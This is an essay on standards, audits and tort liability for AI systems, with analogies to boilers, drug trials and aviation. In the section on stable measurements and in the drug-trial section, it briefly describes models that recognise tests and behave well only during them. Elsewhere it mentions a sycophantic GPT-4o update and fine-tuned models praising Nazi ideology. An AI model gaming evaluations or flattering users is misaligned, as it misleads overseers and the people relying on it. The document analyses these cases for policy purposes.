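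Gaps in the science have also caused some of the delay. Bisconti and Galisai argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) that a standard needs stable methods that independent testers can apply with consistent results, and that AI often lacks them. The order of publication fits this view, since the first standard is about management and those on accuracy and robustness are still unfinished. But the standards on logging and risk management, which depend much less on new research, are also unfinished.

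The two causes are also linked, because a committee can't reach consensus on a method that researchers still dispute. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether another year of meetings could produce the missing text. It could probably produce a format for logs, but no number of meetings could produce a single accuracy threshold that suits every AI system.

### Approving changes in advance

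Medical-device regulators have found a way to deal with software that keeps changing. Normally, a company that significantly changes an approved device has to submit it for review again, which is impractical if it retrains its software every few months. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the company describe future changes, tests and acceptance limits in advance. Once the regulator approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

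- *A description of the changes.* The company lists the specific changes it intends to make, and they must keep the device within its intended use.
- *A protocol.* It sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and how users will receive the update.
- *An impact assessment.* It weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes may affect one another.

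The last part matters because changes that look fine separately can combine badly, as they did in OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o.

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It plans to retrain the software every year as hospitals buy new scanners. Its protocol reserves 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs that it will never use for training, and requires the lower end of the 95% range for the detection rate to be above 88%. With p as the measured rate, the rule is

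p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/400) > 0.88

The company can release the retrained software if it finds at least 364 of the 400. If it finds 372, p is 0.93 and the lower end is 90.5%, so the company can release it. If it finds 360, p is 0.90 and the lower end is 87.1%, so the company has to keep the old version.

The plan also needs to limit the number of attempts. A version whose true detection rate is only 88% has about a 3.5% chance of passing. If the company trained ten such versions and their results were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would pass. A similar protocol would have to cover false alarms, because software that flags every X-ray would find all 400 cases.

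Under this approach, a test measures how accurate the retrained software is, so the company doesn't have to predict that. But it must still predict which changes it will want to make, whether the reserved X-rays will still resemble those of future patients, and which failures the tests need to catch. The reliability of the approval depends on those predictions. For example, if a new scanner produces images unlike any in the reserved set, the software could pass and then miss cases in hospitals that use that scanner.

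These predictions are feasible because the software has a narrow use. It takes one type of image and answers one question, and doctors can usually establish the right answer by other means. The main errors are missed cases and false alarms, which the company can count. A developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of errors to test for. A 2024 plan for fine-tuning GPT-4o on code would probably have included tests for coding skill and perhaps security holes, but few people would have thought to check whether the model praised Nazi ideology after the fine-tuning.

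European law gives companies a related reason to plan. The AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change that was "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The draft of EN 18286 repeats this definition. A change that the company foresaw and assessed at the start is therefore not a substantial modification.

The retailer could write its own plan. The plan might let it retrain the assistant each quarter on new transcripts, using the same base model and method, and release the new version only if a fresh set of 30,000 refund replies contained no false statements. A new base model would fall outside the plan and require a full new set of tests. The plan would work better for refunds than for tone or flattery, because the retailer can't list everything the assistant might say in open conversation.

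### Stable measurements instead of identical outputs

Bisconti and Galisai think standards for AI can work if they no longer require identical outputs. They define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. A tester would fix the random seed and software versions, take a baseline measurement, then vary the conditions as they would vary in real use and report how much the results change. Developers would supply a test environment that outsiders could run themselves.

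How wide the permitted range should be depends on the size of the test. Suppose the retailer's assistant makes 8 false statements per 100,000 replies on average, and a standard requires repeated tests of 100,000 replies to find between 5 and 10. Even if the assistant never changed, about 28% of tests would fall outside that range by chance. A range of 3 to 14 would allow for chance, but it would also let through an assistant that had become noticeably worse. Larger tests would be needed to distinguish such a change from chance.

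Bisconti and Galisai also propose two layers of standards. General standards would prescribe procedures, families of tests and the form of the evidence. Sector standards would then set the thresholds, because an error rate that is tolerable in moderating online posts could be unacceptable in diagnosing patients. A medical standard for triage software, for example, could set a minimum detection rate and require the software's stated confidence to be accurate for different groups of patients. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

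Bisconti and Galisai would have companies set the rule for reassessing a changed system in advance, much as the FDA's plans do. The proposal suits the evidence on random seeds and settings because it treats variation as something to measure. Its weakness is that a measurement can be stable and wrong. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would produce the same reassuring result every time. The proposal includes testing by independent teams who try to provoke failures, but those teams would need tests that the model mistakes for real use.

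### What is ready for a standard

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* They concluded that the answer depends on whether an issue is "trailing-edge", meaning well established, or "leading-edge", meaning that methods are still changing. They recommend that international standards bodies handle trailing-edge issues, mostly through management and process standards. Government AI institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which publishes benchmarks, should write the detailed test specifications because they can revise them quickly.

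Their case study is fairness. For a program that sorts job applicants, researchers have established ways to measure and reduce bias. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. If the program shortlists 50% of men, it passes when it shortlists 42% of women (a ratio of 84%) but fails at 38% (a ratio of 76%). Even this simple rule doesn't suit every country, according to one interviewee, who said that a system built to it would be illegal to use in the UK.

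Fairness is much harder to assess in a language model. If the model writes references for job applicants, there is no selection rate to compare between groups, and subtle differences in praise could matter more than the number of insults. Researchers agree less on what fairness means here, and standards bodies can't publish a standard without consensus.

The interviewees also described problems with the process. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, and newcomers sometimes reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled. Large technology companies can pay experts to work on standards full time, while people from civil society struggle to find five hours a week. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees for their variety and don't claim that one case study represents all of AI. Still, their conclusion fits the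 European record, in which a management standard arrived first.

The retailer would benefit from this division. It could follow a lasting standard that requires it to test for false statements, record the results and act on them, and it could take the current test method from a separate document updated every few months. But that document would come from a body with fewer safeguards against one company's influence.

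### Evaluations in place of standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, worry that people treat AI evaluations as standards. They draw on a US government definition, under which a standard is technical and rests on a consensus of experts in the subject, often reached through a recognised body. Because AI evaluations are also technical, companies and officials often talk about them as if they had expert consensus behind them too. When GPT-4 passed a bar exam, for example, headlines treated the result as a measure of legal ability, although legal work involves much more than answering exam questions. Companies also design many of the evaluations that people use to judge their products.

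Abdu and Jacobs accept that evaluations and standards belong together in many technical fields, but they object that calling a benchmark a standard moves decisions about privacy or civil rights from people who know those subjects to AI experts. The dispute over perplexity illustrates the risk. OpenAI proposed the measure and Anthropic objects to it, so a limit on loss would be contested even though it might look like a neutral technical standard.

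Consensus does not make a measure valid, though. In 2021 most developers would have agreed on Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which turned out to be wrong. A standards body could instead require anyone who proposes a benchmark to give evidence that it is valid and to show that other groups have had a chance to object. Nearly half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed lacked evidence of validity.

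### Audits graded by how much the auditor can check

Companies usually decide which parts of their testing outsiders may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits based on confidential information, including a model's internals, training records and interviews with staff. The auditors would check whether a company's claims are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

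Their four *AI Assurance Levels* describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- *AAL-1* corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for every company whose models are within a year of the best.
- *AAL-2* gives the auditor more access, relies less on the company's word and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it soon for the leading developers.
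- *AAL-3 and AAL-4* take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

A light audit of the retailer might consist of reading its test report and trying the assistant. In a deeper audit, the auditor would rerun the tests on transcripts the retailer didn't choose, and ask staff whether anyone had raised concerns before the launch.

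An audit can also go out of date within days. In August 2025, a routine change to Anthropic's servers greatly increased the number of misdirected requests, so an auditor who had approved the service the week before would have assessed a different system. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they change.

A high assurance level means people can trust the auditor's findings, but it doesn't mean the system is safe. An auditor could establish beyond doubt that a company followed a poor procedure. The value of an audit therefore depends on the standard the auditor applies. This is partly why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and not simply confirm the company's. They also warn that auditors may be lenient with companies that pay them, and recommend a separate body to supervise the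 auditors.

### Whether process standards improve results

There is very little evidence on whether companies that follow AI process standards build safer systems. EN 18286 has had legal force only since October 2026, and the duties it supports haven't begun. Roberts and Ziosi note that no public dataset records who has adopted which standards, so researchers can't compare adopters with other companies. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) mainly describes benefits such as a clearer route to compliance and greater legal certainty, rather than measured reductions in harm.

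Ziosi and colleagues point out that fields such as aviation and medical devices have used risk management standards for decades. That experience is encouraging, but those fields also have licensing, product testing and accident investigations, so it is hard to tell how much the standards contributed. Individual cases don't help much either. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as an early user of ISO/IEC 42001, but Anthropic still had the server faults of 2025, and nobody knows whether it would have had more without the standard.

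Even with a list of adopters, comparing their incidents with other companies' could make a standard look more effective than it is, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt it. Suppose careful companies have 2 incidents a year, careless ones have 6, and the standard has no effect. If 80% of adopters are careful and only 30% of other companies are, adopters will average 2.8 incidents and the others 4.8, so the standard would appear to prevent about 40% of incidents.

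The staggered European dates allow a better comparison. Duties for AI used in recruitment and credit scoring begin eight months before those for AI in medical devices and lifts, so researchers could check whether incidents fall in the first group before they fall in the second. Eight months is short, though, and better reporting could make incidents seem to rise as the rules take effect. Regulators would need to start counting incidents the same way in both groups well before December 2027.

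## How courts and other fields judge good practice when results are uncertain

When an injured person sues, a judge or jury has to decide whether the company was careful enough, even if nobody has measured which precautions work. Boiler makers, doctors and aircraft builders also adopted rules before they could calculate results, so their experience is evidence on whether reliable prediction has to come before standards.

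### Negligence

*Negligence* means injuring someone through a lack of proper care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, writes that it is the only kind of injury claim that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets out what the injured person has to prove:

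- The developer owed them a duty of care.
- The developer fell below the *standard of care*, which is normally what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position.
- This failure caused the injury.
- The injury is of a kind the law compensates, usually bodily harm or damage to property.

Each point has to be more likely than not to be true. Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, expects courts to hold developers to the techniques competent developers commonly use, but not to the latest research.

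The US judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the retailer's assistant sends 365,000 replies a year and makes about 29 false statements (8 per 100,000 replies), each of which costs a customer $50. A regular check costs $500 a year. If it would prevent half of the false statements, it would save customers about $730, so leaving it out would be careless. If it would prevent only a quarter, it would save about $365, and the retailer could reasonably skip it. The court therefore needs only a rough estimate of how many false statements the check would prevent for this retailer, while a design standard for every retailer would require much more information.

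A developer is generally responsible only for *foreseeable* harm. As Choi explains, the developer must have been able to foresee the general type of harm, but not exactly how it would come about. Before 2025, any developer could have foreseen that a chatbot might give dangerous advice, even though none could reasonably have foreseen emergent misalignment. Choi thinks a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls would probably still be responsible, even if the system's particular behaviour was unpredictable.

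Harm can be foreseeable but too unlikely to require a precaution. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball had hit a woman outside the ground. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, so the House of Lords decided that the club had not been negligent. Ramakrishnan quotes one of the judges, who added that nobody should play cricket where it creates a substantial risk. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse a dangerous release by saying it couldn't make the model safer. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence.

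Developers argue that they could not foresee what a user would do. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Proving causation can require more precise predictions. Suppose the retailer carelessly trains on misleading transcripts, and this raises the rate of false statements from 6 to 10 per 100,000. The chance that any particular false statement is due to the transcripts is then 40%, so a customer who has to show that they were more likely than not the cause would lose. On this approach, carelessness has to more than double the rate before any individual can win. Both sides would also struggle to establish the rate of 6 per 100,000 without the transcripts, because retraining without them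 gives somewhat different results with each random seed.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act was negligent because it made a type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happened, a jury may find that the act caused the accident. Under that approach, the customer would only need to show that misleading transcripts make false statements more likely.

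### Custom and published standards as evidence

Following normal industry practice helps a defendant but does not settle the case. In March 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and most tug owners did not supply one. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Similarly, if no AI company tested whether its models flatter users, a court could still find that a careful company would have.

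Courts treat published standards in much the same way. Breaking a safety law can be enough to prove carelessness. Choi says following a recognised AI standard would be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, but not automatic proof. The standard also has to be specific enough for a court to use. Choi criticises NIST's framework for managing AI risk because it leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

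European standards also let the company set most figures, so a court may turn to the company's own documents. If the retailer had set a limit of 10 false statements per 100,000 replies and launched after measuring 20, a customer's lawyer could use that against it. A cautious retailer might therefore set a looser limit, or none.

### A malpractice standard for AI developers

Choi's main concern is that nobody may be able to say what reasonable practice is. *Software as a Profession* (2020) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing said it had followed the proper certification process. Judging whether the programmers had worked with reasonable care was much harder, because legal scholars had not agreed on what reasonable care means for software. Choi's later essay reports that software developers also remain sharply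 divided, with little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer.

Doctors and lawyers face a similar difficulty, because patients die and clients lose cases even when the professional's work is good. US courts have traditionally judged them by *customary care*. The jury decides whether a doctor departed from accepted medical practice, but cannot find the accepted practice unreasonable. Where the profession is divided, following a respectable minority view is enough. Peters (2024) quotes a leading legal text that calls being judged by custom a privilege courts usually deny to other groups.

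In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that malpractice rules should apply to work that meets three conditions. Practitioners have to use judgement because the science is uncertain, that uncertainty also makes bad outcomes unavoidable, and society depends on the service even though it sometimes goes wrong. Choi thinks ordinary software development meets all three, although courts have so far refused to apply malpractice rules to it.

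Choi is less sure about AI. Developers choose many training settings by trial and error, which requires judgement, but they usually choose from what has worked before. Choi describes preparing data as largely routine, but Tülu 3 learned false denials from ordinary-looking data, which suggests otherwise. AI work therefore seems to meet the first condition better than Choi allows.

In 2024 Choi did not think society depended on AI yet. Choi's article therefore recommends *strict liability* for now, which would make developers pay for harm however careful they were. As AI became essential, courts would instead judge developers by customary care where experts disagree and by ordinary reasonable care where they agree. Sharma (2025) notes that Choi stops short of calling for AI engineering to become an organised profession in advance.

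A malpractice standard would let courts judge developers without first deciding which training method is best. Experts would have to describe normal practice in public, and courts could still punish developers for practices that nearly everyone rejects. Choi suggests compiling lists of the worst AI practices, as cybersecurity bodies have begun to do in their field. Experts may find it easier to agree that a retailer shouldn't launch an untested assistant than on which transcripts it should use.

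The weakness is that the industry would largely set its own standard. If developers customarily skipped a useful test, skipping it would be acceptable. Claimants would also need expert witnesses, and Ramakrishnan warns that many suitable experts used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models.

### What courts have decided

One ruling closely matches the retailer's situation. An Air Canada chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot was trained. But the case concerned a company that used a chatbot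 on its website, and the tribunal's decision does not bind other courts.

Courts have said less about the companies that build models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the maker of Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to throw out the main claims, including negligence. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and four related cases, so no jury decided whether they had taken reasonable care.

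*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports other pending cases, in which the attorneys general of eight US states each sued OpenAI on 14 October over the design of ChatGPT. Another possible defence, Section 230, has become weaker. This US law protects online services from many claims over what their users post, but courts have rejected it as a defence for chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

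The arguments in these cases are mostly about procedure. The estate of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on mental health. A court can decide whether a company rushed its tests even if it doesn't know what a different training choice would have done.

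Ramakrishnan would make such cases easier to bring. If a model did something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury could conclude from that behaviour alone that the developer had been careless. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares building the most advanced AI with blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. US law makes people pay for harm from such "abnormally dangerous" activities even if they were careful. Under the usual test, an activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk that reasonable care does not remove. Weil argues that training the most advanced models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, so the dispute is about the risk.

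Strict liability doesn't require a standard of good practice. In the earlier example, the retailer would owe its customers about $1,460 a year for 29 false statements, and would pay for the $500 check if it expected the check to save it more than $500. It would still have to estimate what the check achieves, but no court would have to review the estimate. Weil also argues that negligence law can't deal with harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing the model can itself be careless.

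The main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one student learns to break into a digital wallet and steals the money. If the developer had to pay for such thefts, it might stop offering lessons that help thousands of honest students. Choi adds that strict liability encourages precautions only if developers know how to reduce harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise it only penalizes releasing AI, which may be what some people want if they think AI isn't ready.

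Strict liability also becomes weaker when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion and a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. Without precautions the risk is 2%. The table adds each safety programme's cost to the expected loss, first for the developer and then for society:

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
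|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.40 billion |

A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme, because the developer can't lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives better incentives, since a careful developer may avoid paying, but his own figures show that this advantage is limited. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, which would cost $200 million, the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy, so the stricter standard would produce a less safe model.

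### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive covers software and AI systems, including those supplied online. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses.

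The Directive keeps a defence for what lawyers call *development risks*. A manufacturer doesn't have to pay if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That must have been true when the product went on the market and for as long afterwards as the manufacturer controlled it. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply software updates. A developer that runs its model online could therefore lose the defence when researchers discover the problem, even if nobody knew of it at launch.

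Courts have read the defence narrowly. In 1997 the EU's highest court decided, under the previous directive, that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of normal practice in the industry. In 2001 an English court heard a case about patients infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions. Suppliers had known that some blood carried the virus but had no test to show which bags did. The court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known.

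If courts read the new Directive in the same way, few AI developers will be able to rely on the defence. Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, so a developer could hardly call it unknown, even if nobody could have predicted that a particular dataset would cause it. Companies would then have to pay for some harm they could not have forecast in useful detail. EU countries can also remove the defence for certain products, under strict conditions.

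The retailer faces less risk under the Directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists the damage the Directive covers, including physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and lost personal data. An unpaid refund is not on the list, so the customer would need another claim, such as breach of contract.

The rules also depend on national laws, which only Hungary had adopted by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. In October, the UK's Law Commission proposed similar treatment for software and AI, but that is not yet law.

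### Why liability can discourage testing

A developer that investigates its model may create evidence against itself. Suppose its tests show that the model sometimes encourages self-harm, and it releases the model anyway. An injured user's lawyer can use the results to show that the model causes such harm and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. If the company never ran the tests, the lawyer has less evidence. Ramakrishnan considers this the most troubling effect of liability on AI, because society relies on developers to discover most of the risks.

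Strict liability would not solve the problem. A developer would still want to avoid evidence that its model had caused harm, and it could no longer escape liability by showing that it had tested carefully. Ramakrishnan notes that makers of cars and chemicals face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test or report. California and New York now require the largest AI developers to have safety protocols and report incidents, though Ramakrishnan still calls regulation of this kind in the US "anemic".

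Lawsuits are also slow. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026), an article from the research institute RAND, discusses two verdicts that US juries reached against social media companies in March 2026. It describes litigation as useful for exposing harm but slow compared with how quickly young people take up new technology. By 2025, 64% of American teenagers were already using AI chatbots.

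Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent experts or officials checking that they do. He also suggests higher damages for companies that failed to look for harm, hired no outside evaluators, or left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. These are mostly process standards, so applying them requires little prediction.

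The EU has also moved towards rules made in advance. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 and now relies mainly on the AI Act to prevent harm, alongside the new Directive. Such rules still have to set specific requirements, and regulators in older industries found ways to do this without a full theory.

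### Steam boilers

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts enacted rules for building boilers in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a national code in 1914. Engineers could calculate roughly when a sound boiler would burst, but not how hidden cracks would grow. The code dealt with this by adding a large safety margin:

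maximum working pressure = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

S is the strength of the steel, t its thickness, E the strength of the seam relative to solid plate, R the boiler's radius and F the safety factor, which was 5 for new boilers. With steel of 55,000 pounds per square inch, half an inch thick, a seam 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the boiler should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, and the code allowed a fifth of that, or 147. As materials and inspection improved, the engineers reduced the factor to 4 and, in 1999, to 3.5.

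The code also contained design standards that came from experience. Plates that overlapped at the seam could hide cracks, so larger boilers needed plates that met edge to edge, with metal straps covering the joint. Overlapping seams had failed repeatedly, so nobody needed a complete theory of cracking to write that rule.

AI regulators could use a safety margin where they can measure a failure rate. If the limit were 10 false statements per 100,000 replies, then with a safety factor of 5, the forecast could be no higher than 2. This margin would cover the typical error in OpenAI's deployment simulations, but not the largest. It would not protect against other kinds of failure, such as flattery.

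Boilers were also easier to set standards for. Their designs changed slowly, so a rule based on old explosions still suited new boilers. Inspectors could test each boiler with water at more than its working pressure. An explosion was obvious and affected only the people nearby. The retailer's assistant partly meets these conditions, because it does one job and its mistakes are limited. A general-purpose model has no single equivalent of pressure, and its developer may replace it before anyone has learned much from its failures.

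### Drug trials

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, more than doubled the death rate among patients who had had a heart attack. Doctors had a convincing reason to give such drugs, because patients with extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The trial included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already been shown to reduce. By the final report in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking the two drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

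Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved, although each had a plausible mechanism and supporting laboratory results. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show in well-controlled trials that a drug works. Regulators accept that researchers can't reliably predict this, so they require trial results for each drug and each use.

AI developers can do something similar, often more cheaply. The retailer could randomly assign half its customers to the assistant and half to staff, then count how many in each group receive false information about refunds. If the true rates were 1% for staff and 0.5% for the assistant, a trial with about 6,250 customers in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 enquiries a day, it would take about two weeks.

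The comparison is weaker for general-purpose models. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, whereas a drug's ingredients stay the same after approval. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, but people use chatbots for almost anything. Harm in a drug trial mostly affects the participants, who have agreed to take part, and researchers can stop the trial early, as they did with encainide and flecainide. If an AI agent attacked a computer network during a trial, it might harm people who had not agreed to take part.

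### Early aircraft

In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. They used the formula

lift = k × S × V² × C

where S is the wing's area, V its speed through the air and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. For k, a constant for air pressure, engineers had long used 0.005, but the brothers settled on about 0.0033. For a wing of 510 square feet at 30 miles an hour, with C at 0.5, the old value gives about 1,150 pounds of lift and the new one about 760. Their 1903 aircraft weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, so the correction mattered. Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory of wings only in 1918.

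The tables worked because small wings behaved enough like large ones. Scaling laws similarly let AI developers use small models to predict the loss of larger ones, and, as with the tables, some published constants needed correcting. Developers have no equivalent method for predicting how honest a model will be or how much it will flatter users.

Flying was still dangerous after wind tunnels came into use. In 1938 the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, still classed aviation as an "ultrahazardous" activity subject to strict liability. Its reasons were that pilots could not control aircraft reliably enough, that crashes did serious harm and that flying was not yet common or essential. Choi thinks AI was in a similar position in 2024.

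Much of the later improvement came from investigating accidents. In 1954 two Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to imitate flights. The cabin failed after 3,057 pressure cycles, including the flights it had already made. The manufacturer had tested carefully, and its own test section had lasted more than 16,000 cycles. But engineers had first put that section under much higher pressure, which accidentally made its metal more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft in service.

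The aviation industry had decades to learn from crashes. Arnold Barnett of MIT estimates that the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The same aircraft types stayed in service for years, so a lesson from one crash could protect passengers on hundreds of similar aircraft, and regulators could ground those aircraft until the lesson had been applied.

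AI investigators have one advantage, since a developer can keep an exact copy of a failed model and test it thousands of times. But AI companies mostly investigate their own failures and choose what to publish, whereas aviation has official investigators with legal powers. A faulty update can also reach every user of a model within hours. The retailer's assistant might then give wrong answers about refunds for a day, which the retailer could correct and learn from. If a much more capable model could do irreversible harm, its developer could not rely on learning from the first accident.
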